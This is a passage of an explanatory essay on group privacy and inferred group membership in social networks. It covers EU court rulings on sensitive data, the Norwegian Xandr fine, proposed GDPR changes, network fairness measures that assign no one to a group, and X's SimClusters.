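People in a cluster can also be harmed in less dramatic ways, such as when a lender cuts everyone's credit limit without asking who they are. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that people can lose autonomy and control over their social identity while remaining anonymous. Mittelstadt (2017), in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics*, argues that people grouped by an algorithm share an interest in what others learn about the group and do as a result. He would weigh this interest alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis. Taylor (2016), in *Safety in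 Numbers?*, considers group privacy a necessary part of any global view of privacy.

It's less clear that a cluster can have rights of its own. A congregation can hold a meeting, agree to keep something secret and choose someone to complain on its behalf. The members of a cluster can't do any of this if they don't know the cluster exists. They may all have the same grievance, but each seems to have it as an individual rather than as part of a group.

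This doubt is strongest for groups such as people who drive red cars, who have no other connection to one another. Some communities in a social network, however, will be congregations or groups of friends who already think of themselves as "we". The idea of group privacy is useful even for groups that don't, because it draws attention to harms that removing names does not prevent. But it would go too far if it gave every group a veto over what others may learn about it. A health agency might then be unable to learn that few children in a particular religious community were vaccinated, and those children would suffer as a result.

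### Being recognised

Being placed in a category can be welcome. Some of the Australians who said a feed had recognised their sexuality found the experience validating. The lack of a category can also be an insult. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that forms and databases with no place for non-binary or transgender people may shut them out of services, which the legal scholar Dean Spade calls "administrative violence".

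People who ask for a new category on a form usually want to select it themselves, so their request doesn't invite anyone to guess who belongs in it. TikTok's feed is a harder case, since nobody asked it to work out their sexuality and some people were glad that it did. But the platform couldn't have known in advance who would be glad and who would be frightened. It could provide nearly the same benefit by letting people choose a topic and explore it privately, although this wouldn't help those who didn't yet know what to look for.

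### Measuring discrimination without labelling people

The most practical objection to all these arguments is that discrimination is very hard to detect without categories. Andrus and Villeneuve note that almost every method for finding it in an algorithm requires data on who belongs to which group. Leaving the category out of the data doesn't make the algorithm fair, because other details can stand in for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms. Many local and state records omitted it, which for a time hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

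Tomasev and colleagues give the example of a program that researchers built to find patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. In tests, it identified 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because they knew which patients were women. If such a program worked badly for bisexual men, its makers might well not notice, because medical data often leave out sexual orientation.

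Organisations may be tempted to guess personal characteristics they have no data on. In many fields, the law prevents companies from asking people about a characteristic but not from estimating it to check for discrimination. A common American method predicts race from a person's surname and postcode. A bank might similarly use applicants' friendships to check whether it treated gay applicants fairly, but it would first have to decide which applicants were gay. Researchers have already tried to identify patients' sexual orientation from doctors' notes to assess their care. Tomasev and colleagues warn that this might identify patients who had never told their doctors their orientation.

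One way to reduce the conflict is to test decisions with invented cases. Tomasev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people graded résumés that were identical except that some included items associated with being queer. Those résumés scored significantly lower, which revealed bias without anyone having to guess a real applicant's sexuality. Auditors can test some other decisions the same way, but the method can't show how real employees fare once hired.

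Asking people avoids guessing, but many won't answer unless they trust whoever is asking. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data cooperatives and trusts, in which people pool their data and have a say over the categories and how others use them. Even then, the volunteers' data may help someone infer things about people who stayed out. Encryption can keep a company from seeing individual answers, but Andrus and Villeneuve point out that it doesn't fix categories that don't fit or give people control over them. Another option is Liu and colleagues' similarity kernel, which doesn't use named groups.

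When an organisation guesses people's group membership to check for discrimination, that purpose justifies only limited uses of the guesses. To show that a bank turns down gay applicants more often than others, an auditor needs an estimate for the whole group. The audit does not justify keeping a label in each applicant's file after the estimate is done, or using that label at any time to choose advertisements.

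## How courts and legislation treat inferred group membership

European data protection law can treat an inferred fact as strictly as a disclosed one. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting, storing and publishing. The ban has exceptions, including the person's explicit consent.

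A list of friends may reveal sensitive traits that it doesn't state. *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, a guide from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes how hard it is to tell ordinary data from sensitive data when ordinary data can indirectly reveal sensitive information. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in 2022 in a case about people's partners.

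### What a partner's name reveals

Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests. The country's Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. The head of one such organisation did not file a declaration and argued in court that publishing it would be unlawful.

If a man's declaration says that his partner is called Jonas, readers can work out that he is in a relationship with another man, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. The Lithuanian court asked whether Article 9 covers data from which people can deduce someone's sexual orientation.

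The wording of Article 9 left room for doubt because it refers to data "revealing" religion or politics but "concerning" sexual orientation. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, observed that "revealing" fits facts that people deduce, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct connection. On that reading, the law would protect deduced information about a person's politics but not about their sexual orientation.

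The CJEU rejected the distinction between data "concerning" a sensitive trait and data "revealing" it. The GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, so the two words don't set clearly different standards. The court also reasoned that the law aims for a high level of protection, which anyone could avoid by publishing information that implies a sensitive fact without stating it. It concluded that data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation are sensitive data.

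They also found the publication largely unnecessary. The website could have said that an official had a partner and listed the partner's interests without giving a name. Many of the people named held no public post, so fighting corruption was a much weaker reason to expose them.

Inferring someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name depends on a connection between two people, as community detection does. But a partner's name makes the inference nearly certain, while having many gay friends only makes it more likely that someone is gay. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the court held that an order for medicines counts as health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. The court set no minimum probability, so it's hard to predict whether judges would find that the 60% chance of belonging to a minority in the earlier example reveals anything about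 a particular member of the community. Data that hint at a sensitive category don't always fall within it. In July 2026, the court held that data about athletes' doping violations are not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026).

### Wrong guesses and other people's openness

A dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority led to a second important ruling, the CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Facebook was collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking the data to their accounts. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal sensitive information about a user or anyone else. It applies regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

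Under the ruling, if community detection leads a platform to mark a straight man as gay because of his friends, the platform can't defend itself by pointing out that the label is false. The ruling also helps people who never joined the platform but appear in a friend's contact list.

Article 9 makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU held that this exception covers only facts about the person who published them. So even if the openly lesbian women in Maria's community have made their own orientation public, that does not give a platform the right to process a conclusion about Maria.

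The exception is narrow even for the women themselves. It applies only if they clearly chose to make the information available to an unlimited number of people, with settings they understood. Visiting a website doesn't meet that standard, and neither does clicking "Like" where only friends can see it.

However, the GDPR doesn't govern purely private activities, so a colleague who looks through Maria's friend list out of curiosity and draws a conclusion doesn't break it.

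### From a numbered cluster to an advertising audience

Suppose a platform divides its users into communities to decide which posts to recommend, and labels each member of one community with the number 17. The number is personal data because the platform knows who its users are. It is less clear whether the number is also sensitive data. Under the Meta ruling, it doesn't matter whether the platform aims to learn anyone's religion. The Lithuanian ruling covers data that reveal sensitive information only when compared with other data, and the platform also holds the profiles of members who state their religion.

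The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether Facebook's data actually allowed sensitive facts to be revealed. Many communities in a social network form around a school or a suburb and would reveal no sensitive facts. The platform could test whether a community reveals religion by comparing it with its members' stated religions, but that comparison is itself the inference the law restricts.

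The law is much clearer once an operator names the cluster. If the operator records the members as "probably Muslim", Article 9 of the GDPR applies, even to members who are not Muslim. The operator would then need each member's explicit consent or another exception. Consent would be awkward to get, because a message asking a user for permission to record her as "probably a lesbian" would reveal the guess to her and to anyone else who saw her phone.

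A Norwegian decision from October 2026 suggests that an operator would not avoid the problem by giving the cluster a harmless name or offering it to advertisers unnamed. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company now part of Microsoft, for its handling of data about users of Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people.

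Xandr took part in real-time bidding, in which advertisers bid to show an advertisement to a particular user. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Xandr processed at least the fact that people were using Grindr, their advertising IDs and their IP addresses. The Norwegian data protection authority treated this as data concerning sexual orientation, although it didn't find that Xandr had labelled anyone gay. PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations* reports that a Norwegian court had similarly ruled in October 2025 that an identifier showing that someone used Grindr was information about their sexual orientation.

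Using Grindr is far stronger evidence that someone is gay than belonging to a cluster where 60% of people are gay, so a platform could argue that the Norwegian cases don't apply to its clusters. That argument would be harder to make if the platform sold access to a cluster because its members were likely to be gay.

Xandr had relied on invalid consent collected by Grindr. The Norwegian authority held that every company jointly responsible for the data must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use. An advertiser that helps decide how a platform uses a sensitive cluster may therefore have to check consent itself rather than rely on the platform.

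The case also shows how slowly the law can work. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decision came almost seven years after the Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020. Xandr deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation. It was fined 92 million kroner, or about €8.5 million, and could still appeal. The authority based the maximum fine on Xandr's own turnover, which gave a ceiling of €20 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so using Microsoft's turnover would have put the ceiling in the billions.

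The evidence came from a security firm that tested what Grindr sent to advertising companies. Outsiders cannot run this kind of test on a platform that divides its users into communities on its own servers, because the platform sends out nothing they could test.

The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, even with their consent. A platform that let a college aim its nursing advertisement at "gay men" would break this rule and might also break the GDPR. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use a person's biometric data, such as their face, to infer their religion, politics or sexual orientation. This ban would cover a program that guesses sexuality from photographs, but not one that guesses it from friendships.

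### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A draft that leaked shortly beforehand would have limited the special protection for facts such as religion and sexual orientation to data that reveal them directly. That limit would have largely undone the Lithuanian ruling, but the Commission left it out of the formal proposal.

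The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. National governments rejected this in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that their position keeps the existing definition. The changes White lists to the treatment of sensitive data concern AI training and biometric verification.

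The plan for AI training would create a new exception to Article 9. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the idea, describes the Commission's version as covering sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. A company that trained a program to find gay users would be using their sexual orientation on purpose, so such an exception shouldn't help it. A later draft from the governments' negotiations, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, would also have excluded from the exception anything people type into an AI system, such as what a woman tells a chatbot about her sexuality.

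None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in the German news article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February and must then negotiate with the governments. Until any of this becomes law, the two CJEU rulings apply to the GDPR as it stands.

### Solove's bind

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that any law of this type can handle inference. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), he argues that privacy laws "are in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences.

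A law that ignores inferences may require a company to tell people what it collects and let them refuse, but people can't sensibly agree to share data if they don't know what the company will deduce from it. Solove recalls a 2012 newspaper story about the retailer Target, which worked out that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. The customers thought they were telling the shop only that they had bought lotion. Solow-Niederman (2022) makes the related argument in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that nobody can anticipate which data need protecting when machine learning can draw insights from seemingly irrelevant details.

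If the law recognises inferences, it has to treat data as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from them. Solove thinks this makes it nearly impossible to say which data are not sensitive. He cites a review of 327 studies that inferred attributes such as religion, health and sexual orientation, and work that inferred people's race from Facebook likes with 95% success. The 95% figure measures how often a program could tell which of two people, one black and one white, was which. Labelling everyone on a platform correctly is harder than this, especially when the group is small.

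His argument still describes the CJEU's position fairly well. If a friend list is sensitive whenever someone's religion can be deduced from it, most friend lists on a large platform might qualify, and the platform would need explicit consent just to store them.

Inferred conclusions are easier to classify as sensitive than the data behind them. A court can decide that a column headed "probably gay" is sensitive without a general theory of which data are sensitive. A law could focus on such labels and how companies use them, and leave lists of friends under the ordinary rules. However, it would miss a company that never records a label but lets a program treat one cluster of people differently.

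### Rules in American states

Colorado comes close to this approach. According to *Privacy by proxy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the state regulates "sensitive data inferences", such as deducing someone's religion from location data that show a visit to a mosque. A company that makes such an inference without consent generally has to delete it within hours. The rule applies to the inference, so location data don't become sensitive just because someone could use them to make one. Labeling a detected community "probably Muslim" would plausibly fall under the rule, while labeling it "17" would not unless the company used that number to indicate religion.

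Many other states offer less protection. StateScoop, a news site covering state government technology, reports that state laws often leave inferences out of both the right to have data deleted and the definition of sensitive data. If a man in such a state asked a platform to delete the posts and contacts he had uploaded, the platform might still be free to keep its inference that he is gay.

People whose details come from someone else are in an even weaker position. IAPP points out that a company can't easily notify a person who has never given it any information, and argues that neither the GDPR nor American law clearly addresses someone who is "discovered" through a friend's profile. This slightly overstates the gap in the GDPR, since the Meta ruling expressly covers sensitive information about people who don't use the service.

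### Groups without identifiable members

The GDPR protects only individuals, and only if someone can identify them. A person counts as identifiable if anyone has the means to identify them and is reasonably likely to use those means. This test is now in the GDPR's introductory recitals, and a paper from the Council of the EU explains a proposal to move part of that text into the binding articles.

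Deleting names from social network data usually won't be enough to pass this test. Records that still show each person's links may be identifiable, as the attacks on anonymised networks demonstrated, and if they are, the GDPR still applies. A company falls outside the GDPR only if it removes those links, for example by publishing just the finding from the earlier example that some phone customers gather at the same building every Friday.

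The worshippers then have no rights over that finding under the GDPR, so they can't ask to see it, correct it or object to it. Philosophers who defend group privacy want to fill this gap, but the GDPR gives a group no claim of its own.

The GDPR applies again when someone uses the finding against an identifiable person. If a bank lowers a customer's credit limit because his phone was at the building on Fridays, it is processing data about him, and he can invoke Article 9 if the data reveal his religion. Someone who reads the published finding and waits outside the building may not need to process any personal data. Criminal law can punish an assault, but the GDPR would not have stopped the company from publishing the time and place.

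## Experiments with fairness measures that assign no one to a group

An auditor who wants to know whether a platform treats gay users worse than straight ones normally has to know, or guess, who is gay. Liu and colleagues looked for a way to measure and reduce such inequality without deciding who belongs to which group. They chose not to run community detection and treat each community as a group, partly because doing so risks attribute disclosure and re-identification, and partly because the communities often make poor groups. The division is sensitive to the algorithm's settings, and some networks don't divide neatly, such as those with a well-connected core and an outer ring of people who have links to the core but few to one another.

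One such measure calculates, for each user, an average of the outcomes of everyone in the network, giving the most weight to people who are close to that user. If these averages differ a lot between users, a benefit such as a job advertisement is reaching some parts of the network and missing others. Where people mostly befriend others of their own religion, the measure will pick up inequality between religions, even though nobody has listed the religions or assigned anyone to one.

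Under individual fairness, an earlier idea in computer science, people count as similar if they deserve the same treatment, and a fair system gives them similar outcomes. Liu and colleagues use similarity in almost the opposite way. They treat people as similar if they belong to the same social circles, and consider a system fair if it spreads its benefits across different circles.

### From a list of links to a measure of inequality

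The calculation has five steps:

1. Give each user an embedding. The technique, Laplacian Eigenmaps, makes the sum of wᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² over all pairs as small as possible, where zᵢ is user i's list of numbers and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between users i and j. Extra conditions rule out the useless solution of giving everyone the same list.
2. Compare every pair of lists by the cosine of the angle between them, and rescale the results to run from 0 for the least similar pair to 1 for the most similar.
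3. Divide each column of the resulting table by its total, so that every person has the same influence overall. This gives the similarity kernel, K.
4. Replace each person's outcome with a weighted average. If y is the list of outcomes and 1 is a list of ones, the averages are Ky/K1. Ky adds up the outcomes using the weights in each row, and dividing by K1, the total of those weights, turns the sums into averages.
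5. Measure how unequal the averages are.

Economists have a family of measures for the last step. A simple one is half the squared coefficient of variation, or the variance divided by twice the square of the mean. It is zero when everyone has the same outcome, and it doesn't change if every outcome doubles.

Suppose four users have outcomes of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the inequality is 0.125. If a partition puts the first two users in one community and the last two in another, each user's outcome equals their community's average, so all of the inequality lies between the communities.

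Now replace the partition with a kernel. Each user gives a weight of 0.4 to each member of their own pair, themselves included, and 0.1 to each member of the other pair. The first user's average is

0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6.

The four averages are 2.6, 2.6, 1.4 and 1.4. Their mean is still 2, but their variance is only 0.36, so the measured inequality is 0.045. Softening the memberships has reduced the measured inequality by almost two-thirds, although no user is better or worse off.

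The other 0.08 is now inequality within each user's surroundings, which mix people on 3 with people on 1. Economists could already split total inequality into between-group and within-group parts when the groups form a partition. Liu and colleagues proved that the same split works for any kernel whose columns all have the same total.

The measure distinguishes inequality that follows the network from inequality that doesn't. If the outcomes were 3, 1, 3 and 1, so that each pair had one high and one low outcome, total inequality would still be 0.125. But every weighted average would be 2, so the measured gap would be zero.

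A company could exploit this sensitivity to the kernel by choosing one that lowers its score. The gap in the example would vanish if everyone had equal weight, and it would be 0.125 again if users gave weight only to themselves. A falling score is evidence of fairer treatment only if the kernel has stayed the same. An outside auditor should require the company to commit to a kernel before anyone looks at the outcomes.

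The measure also gives small groups little weight, because every person counts equally. Suppose members of a minority get 1 and everyone else gets 2. The inequality between the groups is 0.056 if the minority is half the population, but only 0.006 if it is 5%. Liu and colleagues mention that members of small groups could be given more weight, but they didn't try it. This would be awkward for a method that avoids identifying those members.

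### Friendships that form for other reasons

People also make friends through hobbies, schools and neighbourhoods, so the kernel mixes sensitive similarities with harmless ones. Liu and colleagues worked out how far the harmless ones can distort the measure in a simple case. A sensitive attribute divides the population into two equal halves, and half of all people receive some benefit. Let s be the weight that the sensitive attribute contributes to the kernel, and c the most that all the other attributes together contribute. If the true inequality between the two halves is Δ, the measured inequality lies between

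(s/(s + c))² Δ and Δ + (c/(s + c))² (1 − Δ).

Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other receive the benefit. The true inequality is then 0.16, using the full squared coefficient of variation, as Liu and colleagues did for this result, rather than half of it. The measured figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.21 if other attributes contribute a third as much weight as the sensitive one, and from 0.04 to 0.37 if they contribute as much.

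The measure gives the lowest figure when the other attributes make everyone equally similar to everyone else, which blurs the groups together. It gives the highest when another attribute exactly matches who received the benefit. For example, a bank might lend only to people in one suburb, and friendships might follow suburbs as much as religion. Even if both religions received the same share of loans, the measure could return 0.25, the figure for a true gap of 75% to 25%. The inequality between suburbs would be real, but an auditor would be wrong to call it religious discrimination.

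This result is hard to apply to real minorities because the proof assumes that the sensitive groups are the same size and that each of the other attributes also divides people into equal groups. A religious or sexual minority is usually much smaller than the majority. An auditor also can't work out s and c from the links alone. To find out how much of the similarity comes from religion, the auditor would need to know the religion of at least some users.

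### Sharing out a benefit

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four networks whose users had a recorded attribute: party for American political blogs, department for staff who emailed one another at a European research institution, country for Last.fm users in Asia, and gender for Deezer users in Europe. The method used only links, so they used the recorded attributes to check whether it had reduced inequality between the real groups. They first filtered the data to make the communities more distinct. In the email and music networks, they dropped everyone with fewer than five neighbours, so those tests exclude the people about whom the network contains the least information.

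The first experiment used the blogs and the email network. The researchers gave each blog or person a positive or negative label, where a positive label might stand for access to some resource. At the start, only members of selected groups had positive labels. A program then changed as few labels as possible to raise everyone's weighted average to a chosen minimum, while keeping the total number of positive labels the same. The researchers raised the minimum until the program could no longer find a solution.

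On the blogs, inequality between the parties fell from 0.85 to 0.04, and the program changed 32% of the labels. On the email network, inequality between departments fell from 2.45 to 0.09, and the program changed 29% of the labels. The starting figures depend on the number and size of the groups, so it is more useful to compare the start and end of each test than to compare the two tests.

These reductions are large for a program that had no data on anyone's party or department. But the total number of positive labels was fixed, so each new one was taken from somebody else. Among the 1,222 blogs, about 195 lost a positive label and about 195 gained one. A lender or employer that redistributed its decisions on this scale would have to tell the people who lost out that the reason was how well their friends were doing, and not many people would accept that explanation.

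Position in the network also affected who received the benefit, independently of party or department. Blogs with few links and a marginal position were more likely than central ones to receive a positive label. In the email network, the pattern was generally the reverse. An organisation that used the method to remove one inequality might therefore create another between popular and isolated people.

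The experiment also started from an extreme case in which whole groups had nothing. Real discrimination is usually less complete, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find a modest gap.

### Spreading information

The second experiment looked at how news, such as a job opening or health advice, spreads through a network. An organisation can tell only a few people directly. Each person who hears the news then gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour, and succeeds with a fixed probability. The organisation has to choose the first recipients so that the news doesn't stay within one part of the network.

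Liu and colleagues chose recipients one at a time, each time picking the person who would most raise the lowest weighted average of people's probabilities of hearing the news. They compared this method with one that aims to reach as many people as possible, an older one that helps the person least likely to hear the news, and a version of their own that replaces the kernel with communities found by Louvain.

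The kernel did best on the blogs, where it produced much lower inequality between the parties however many recipients the organisation could choose. On Last.fm it produced the lowest inequality with more than ten recipients, and on the email network it usually did so with more than twenty.

Louvain did very badly on the blogs because it wrongly identified some small, disconnected communities as groups. The program was designed to help the worst-off community, so a tiny one that the news rarely reached could dominate every decision. Suppose there are two such communities of three blogs each. Until both contain a recipient, the worst-off community has almost no chance of receiving the news, and the program gives almost no credit for choosing a recipient that would reach hundreds of blogs elsewhere. Weighted averages avoid this because everyone's surroundings extend at least a little into the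 rest of the network.

Part of the failure came from the goal rather than the partition. When the researchers replaced "help the worst-off community" with a goal that counts gains to every community, Louvain did clearly better on the blogs and on Last.fm. The kernel still gave the lowest inequality on the blogs and the email network, but on Last.fm the two were about equal when there were many recipients. Changing the goal could therefore remove much of the disadvantage of using communities without a kernel, but it would still require putting everyone in a group.

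The comparison also slightly favoured the kernel. The researchers tried several embedding sizes and reported the one that most reduced inequality between the recorded groups, which nobody could identify without the labels. This probably made little difference, since other sizes gave comparable results, and the researchers note that one can also choose the size from the structure of the network. But somebody still has to know the groups to find out whether the method is working.

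### Recommending music

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to show each artist or song equally to users in different groups, as one might want to show a job advertisement equally to men and women. They ranked 40 items for each user and varied how much weight the program gave to fairness relative to users' tastes. The Last.fm data covered 2,785 users in nine countries, and the Deezer data covered 1,090 users with a recorded gender.

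On Last.fm, Liu and colleagues found that the kernel balanced fairness and taste better than equalising every individual user did, and that knowing users' countries worked better still. The kernel only matched Louvain because friendships on Last.fm follow country so closely that Louvain finds the countries very well.

On Deezer, neither the kernel nor Louvain improved on equalising individuals, and both did far worse than a program that was given each user's gender. The assortativity for gender was only 0.02, so people close to one another in the network were about as mixed by gender as the whole population. The kernel did no extra harm, but a platform with only the Deezer network and no labels might adopt the method and believe that it was treating women and men equally.

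Across the four networks, the method worked where assortativity was between 0.72 and 0.90, and where an observer could also guess a person's party, department or country from their links. It failed on Deezer, where links revealed almost nothing about gender. These results suggest that the people the method can help most are often those whose links already expose their group membership.

Sarigol and colleagues' classifier missed some gay men because nearly all their friends were straight. These men were in the opposite position. Suppose a platform gives gay men an outcome of 1 and everyone else 2, and gay men make up 10% of the weight in a gay man's surroundings and 5% in a straight man's. The weighted averages would be 1.90 for gay men and 1.95 for straight men. The measure would show a gap of only 0.05, even though the platform gives gay men half as much as everyone else, because the mostly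 straight friendships that protect these men from outing would also hide the discrimination against them.

### How much privacy the method offers

Liu and colleagues say that their method gives no formal privacy guarantee. They call it "reasonably privacy respecting" because it doesn't use or infer a sensitive attribute at any step. Elsewhere they go further and say it avoids the privacy problems of dividing the network into groups. The more modest description is easier to defend. An organisation using the method never writes "probably Muslim" beside anyone's name, which removes the label that people object to most. But it does create a detailed table of who is close to whom, and someone might be able to recover the groups from that table.

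The organisation also needs data on the whole social network. A bank that wants to check its lending would have to obtain data on its applicants' friendships, which most banks don't have and many applicants would not want to share. Liu and colleagues think the method mainly suits internet platforms that already hold such data. For other organisations, collecting a social network to avoid asking about religion could intrude more on people's privacy than asking.

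### Later work on fairness without labels

Researchers have continued to look for signs of unfairness in data without group labels. *Grad2Fair* (2026) criticises methods that predict people's demographic groups and then correct for inequality between the predicted groups, because the predictions often differ from the true distribution. The correction may therefore help less than expected or even make the inequality worse. This is a practical reason to avoid guessing people's groups, in addition to privacy and dignity.

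*Grad2Fair* uses gradients instead of closeness in the network. When a program learns from examples, the gradient for each example shows how changing the program's settings would reduce its error on that example. If a program makes different kinds of mistakes about men and women, the gradients for the two groups may differ, and a developer can use the difference as a warning sign without knowing anyone's gender.

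How well this works again depends on the data. On the German dataset, the gradients of the demographic groups hardly overlapped. On Pokec-z, they overlapped completely, so they carried little information about who belonged to which group. Where the gradients separate the groups cleanly, anyone who obtained them could presumably use them to guess people's membership, so switching from links to gradients may move the privacy risk to the gradients.

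Other researchers accept that an organisation knows people's groups and focus on using that knowledge fairly. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) covers predicting future links, as platforms do when they suggest friends. It aims for predictions that are accurate on average for every pair of demographic groups, allowing for people who belong to several groups at once. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) addresses the common case where an organisation has only a little demographic information.

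*MOUFLON* (2025) describes a community detection method that accounts for fairness as it forms communities. The method searches much as Louvain does, but also scores each division by how closely the mix of sensitive groups in every community matches the mix in the whole network. The user chooses how to weight this score against the density of links.

A perfectly balanced division could also make a published list of communities safer. If a minority made up 5% of a platform and 5% of every community, knowing someone's community would reveal nothing about whether they belonged to the minority. But to produce such a division, the operator would need to know which users belong to the minority, and many users would prefer it not to have that data. The links would also remain available, so anyone could still run ordinary Louvain on them.

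### Belonging to several groups by degree

Another approach keeps the groups but lets people belong to several. *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels* (Airoldi, Blei and colleagues, 2007) gives every person a share in each hidden group, and the shares add up to one. For each possible link between two people, the model randomly draws a group for each person according to that person's shares, and the chance of a link depends on the two groups drawn. A person can therefore act as a colleague toward one acquaintance and as a fellow singer toward another. *A Tensor Approach to Learning Mixed Membership Community Models* (2013) explains that the ordinary stochastic block model is the special case in which each person belongs entirely to one group.

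Suppose Maria belongs 60% to her workplace and 40% to her lesbian choir, and the chance of a link is 20% when two people draw the same group and 5% when they don't. Her chance of a link with someone who belongs wholly to the workplace is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%.

With someone who belongs wholly to the choir, it is 11%. An analyst works backward from the observed links to the shares that best explain them. The exact calculation is intractable even for small networks, so Airoldi and colleagues developed a fast approximation.

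They demonstrated it on 18 novices at a monastery in New England, whom the researcher Sampson had studied in the 1960s. Sampson spent months there and asked the novices whom they liked and esteemed, and who influenced them. He concluded that there were three factions, which he called the loyal opposition, the young Turks and the outcasts, as well as a few waverers who took no side. While he was there, the monastery expelled two leaders of the young Turks over religious differences, and other members of the faction then resigned.

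The model also produced three groups from the novices' answers alone, and they matched Sampson's factions. Most novices belonged almost entirely to a single group. The two expelled leaders had ties to all three, and two of the three waverers, Victor and Ramuald, had divided memberships. The third, Amand, appeared to belong to a single faction in the combined data, but his divided position showed when Airoldi and colleagues analysed relations such as influence and praise separately.

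A model that allows partial membership can therefore expose people about as much as a partition does. An abbot who wanted to know which novices supported the expelled leaders could have identified them from their membership shares. He would also have learned who was undecided, which a partition hides by placing everyone on one side. For someone quietly leaving a congregation, a falling share could be more dangerous than a fixed label because it might reveal the change before they had told anyone.

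The shares are also easy to misread. Maria's 40% describes how her links divide between two groups, not the probability that she is a lesbian. That probability could be close to 100% if everyone in the choir is a lesbian, or much lower if many straight women sing in it.

### Overlapping communities at Twitter and X

Twitter, now called X, has used overlapping membership on a very large scale. *SimClusters* (Satuluri, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that represents users and posts by the communities they are connected to, so that the platform can recommend posts to users. X's help page *Communities Recommendations* explains how the system works.

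The system first groups the 20 million most-followed accounts. It treats two accounts as similar if many of the same people follow both, discards the weak similarities, and runs community detection on the rest. This produces about 145,000 communities. Each of these accounts belongs to at most one community, so the first stage is close to a partition.

In the next stage, the system counts how many accounts in each community a user follows, so a user can now belong to several communities. If all accounts count equally and Maria follows six accounts in a community around choral music, three in one around lesbian writers and one in one around football, her scores are 6, 3 and 1. The system then removes weak scores as noise. It also recalculates the scores of the popular accounts so that they too can belong to several communities. Each new post starts with no scores and gains those of every user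 who likes it.

Twitter wrote in its 2023 description of its recommendation algorithm that it updated the communities every three weeks. They ranged from a few thousand users, for groups of friends, to hundreds of millions, for news and popular culture. A single congregation would usually be too small to have its own community, but a religious or sexual minority across a country would be large enough.

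The scores, which X describes as "interpretable", can help an engineer see why the system recommended a post, but they also create a privacy risk. Anyone with access to them could list all the users with a high score in the community around lesbian writers. Allowing Maria to belong to two other communities as well wouldn't keep her off that list. X doesn't describe using the system to identify members of minorities, and a high score may reflect only an interest in the subject.

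One use of the scores could nevertheless reveal an inference to other people. X has Communities, groups that users join openly and whose posts anyone on the platform can see. According to its help page, X may suggest a Community to a user or suggest that a Community's members add other accounts, and similarity between SimClusters scores is one of the criteria for these suggestions. If X suggested that members of a lesbian Community add Maria, they might draw a conclusion about her that she had never chosen to share. She would become a member only if she accepted an invitation, a protection that the students in the Queer Chorus didn't have on Facebook. But even if she refused, members would already have seen the suggestion.

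X appears to have stopped using SimClusters for its main feed, though perhaps not everywhere. In September 2025, a public code repository from X still listed SimClusters among the models shared by different parts of the platform. The description that X (2026) published in May with new code for the feed doesn't mention SimClusters. According to Social Media Today, X's owner, Elon Musk, says the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. But in June 2026, the help page still described SimClusters as a way to choose which Communities to recommend.

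The new system converts each user's past likes, replies, shares and other actions into an embedding and looks for posts whose embeddings match it well. A larger model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then predicts how the user would react to each post. Like Liu and colleagues' kernel, this system describes people by similarity and doesn't need a list of communities. However, X adopted it to predict what people will click on rather than to protect anyone from being categorised.

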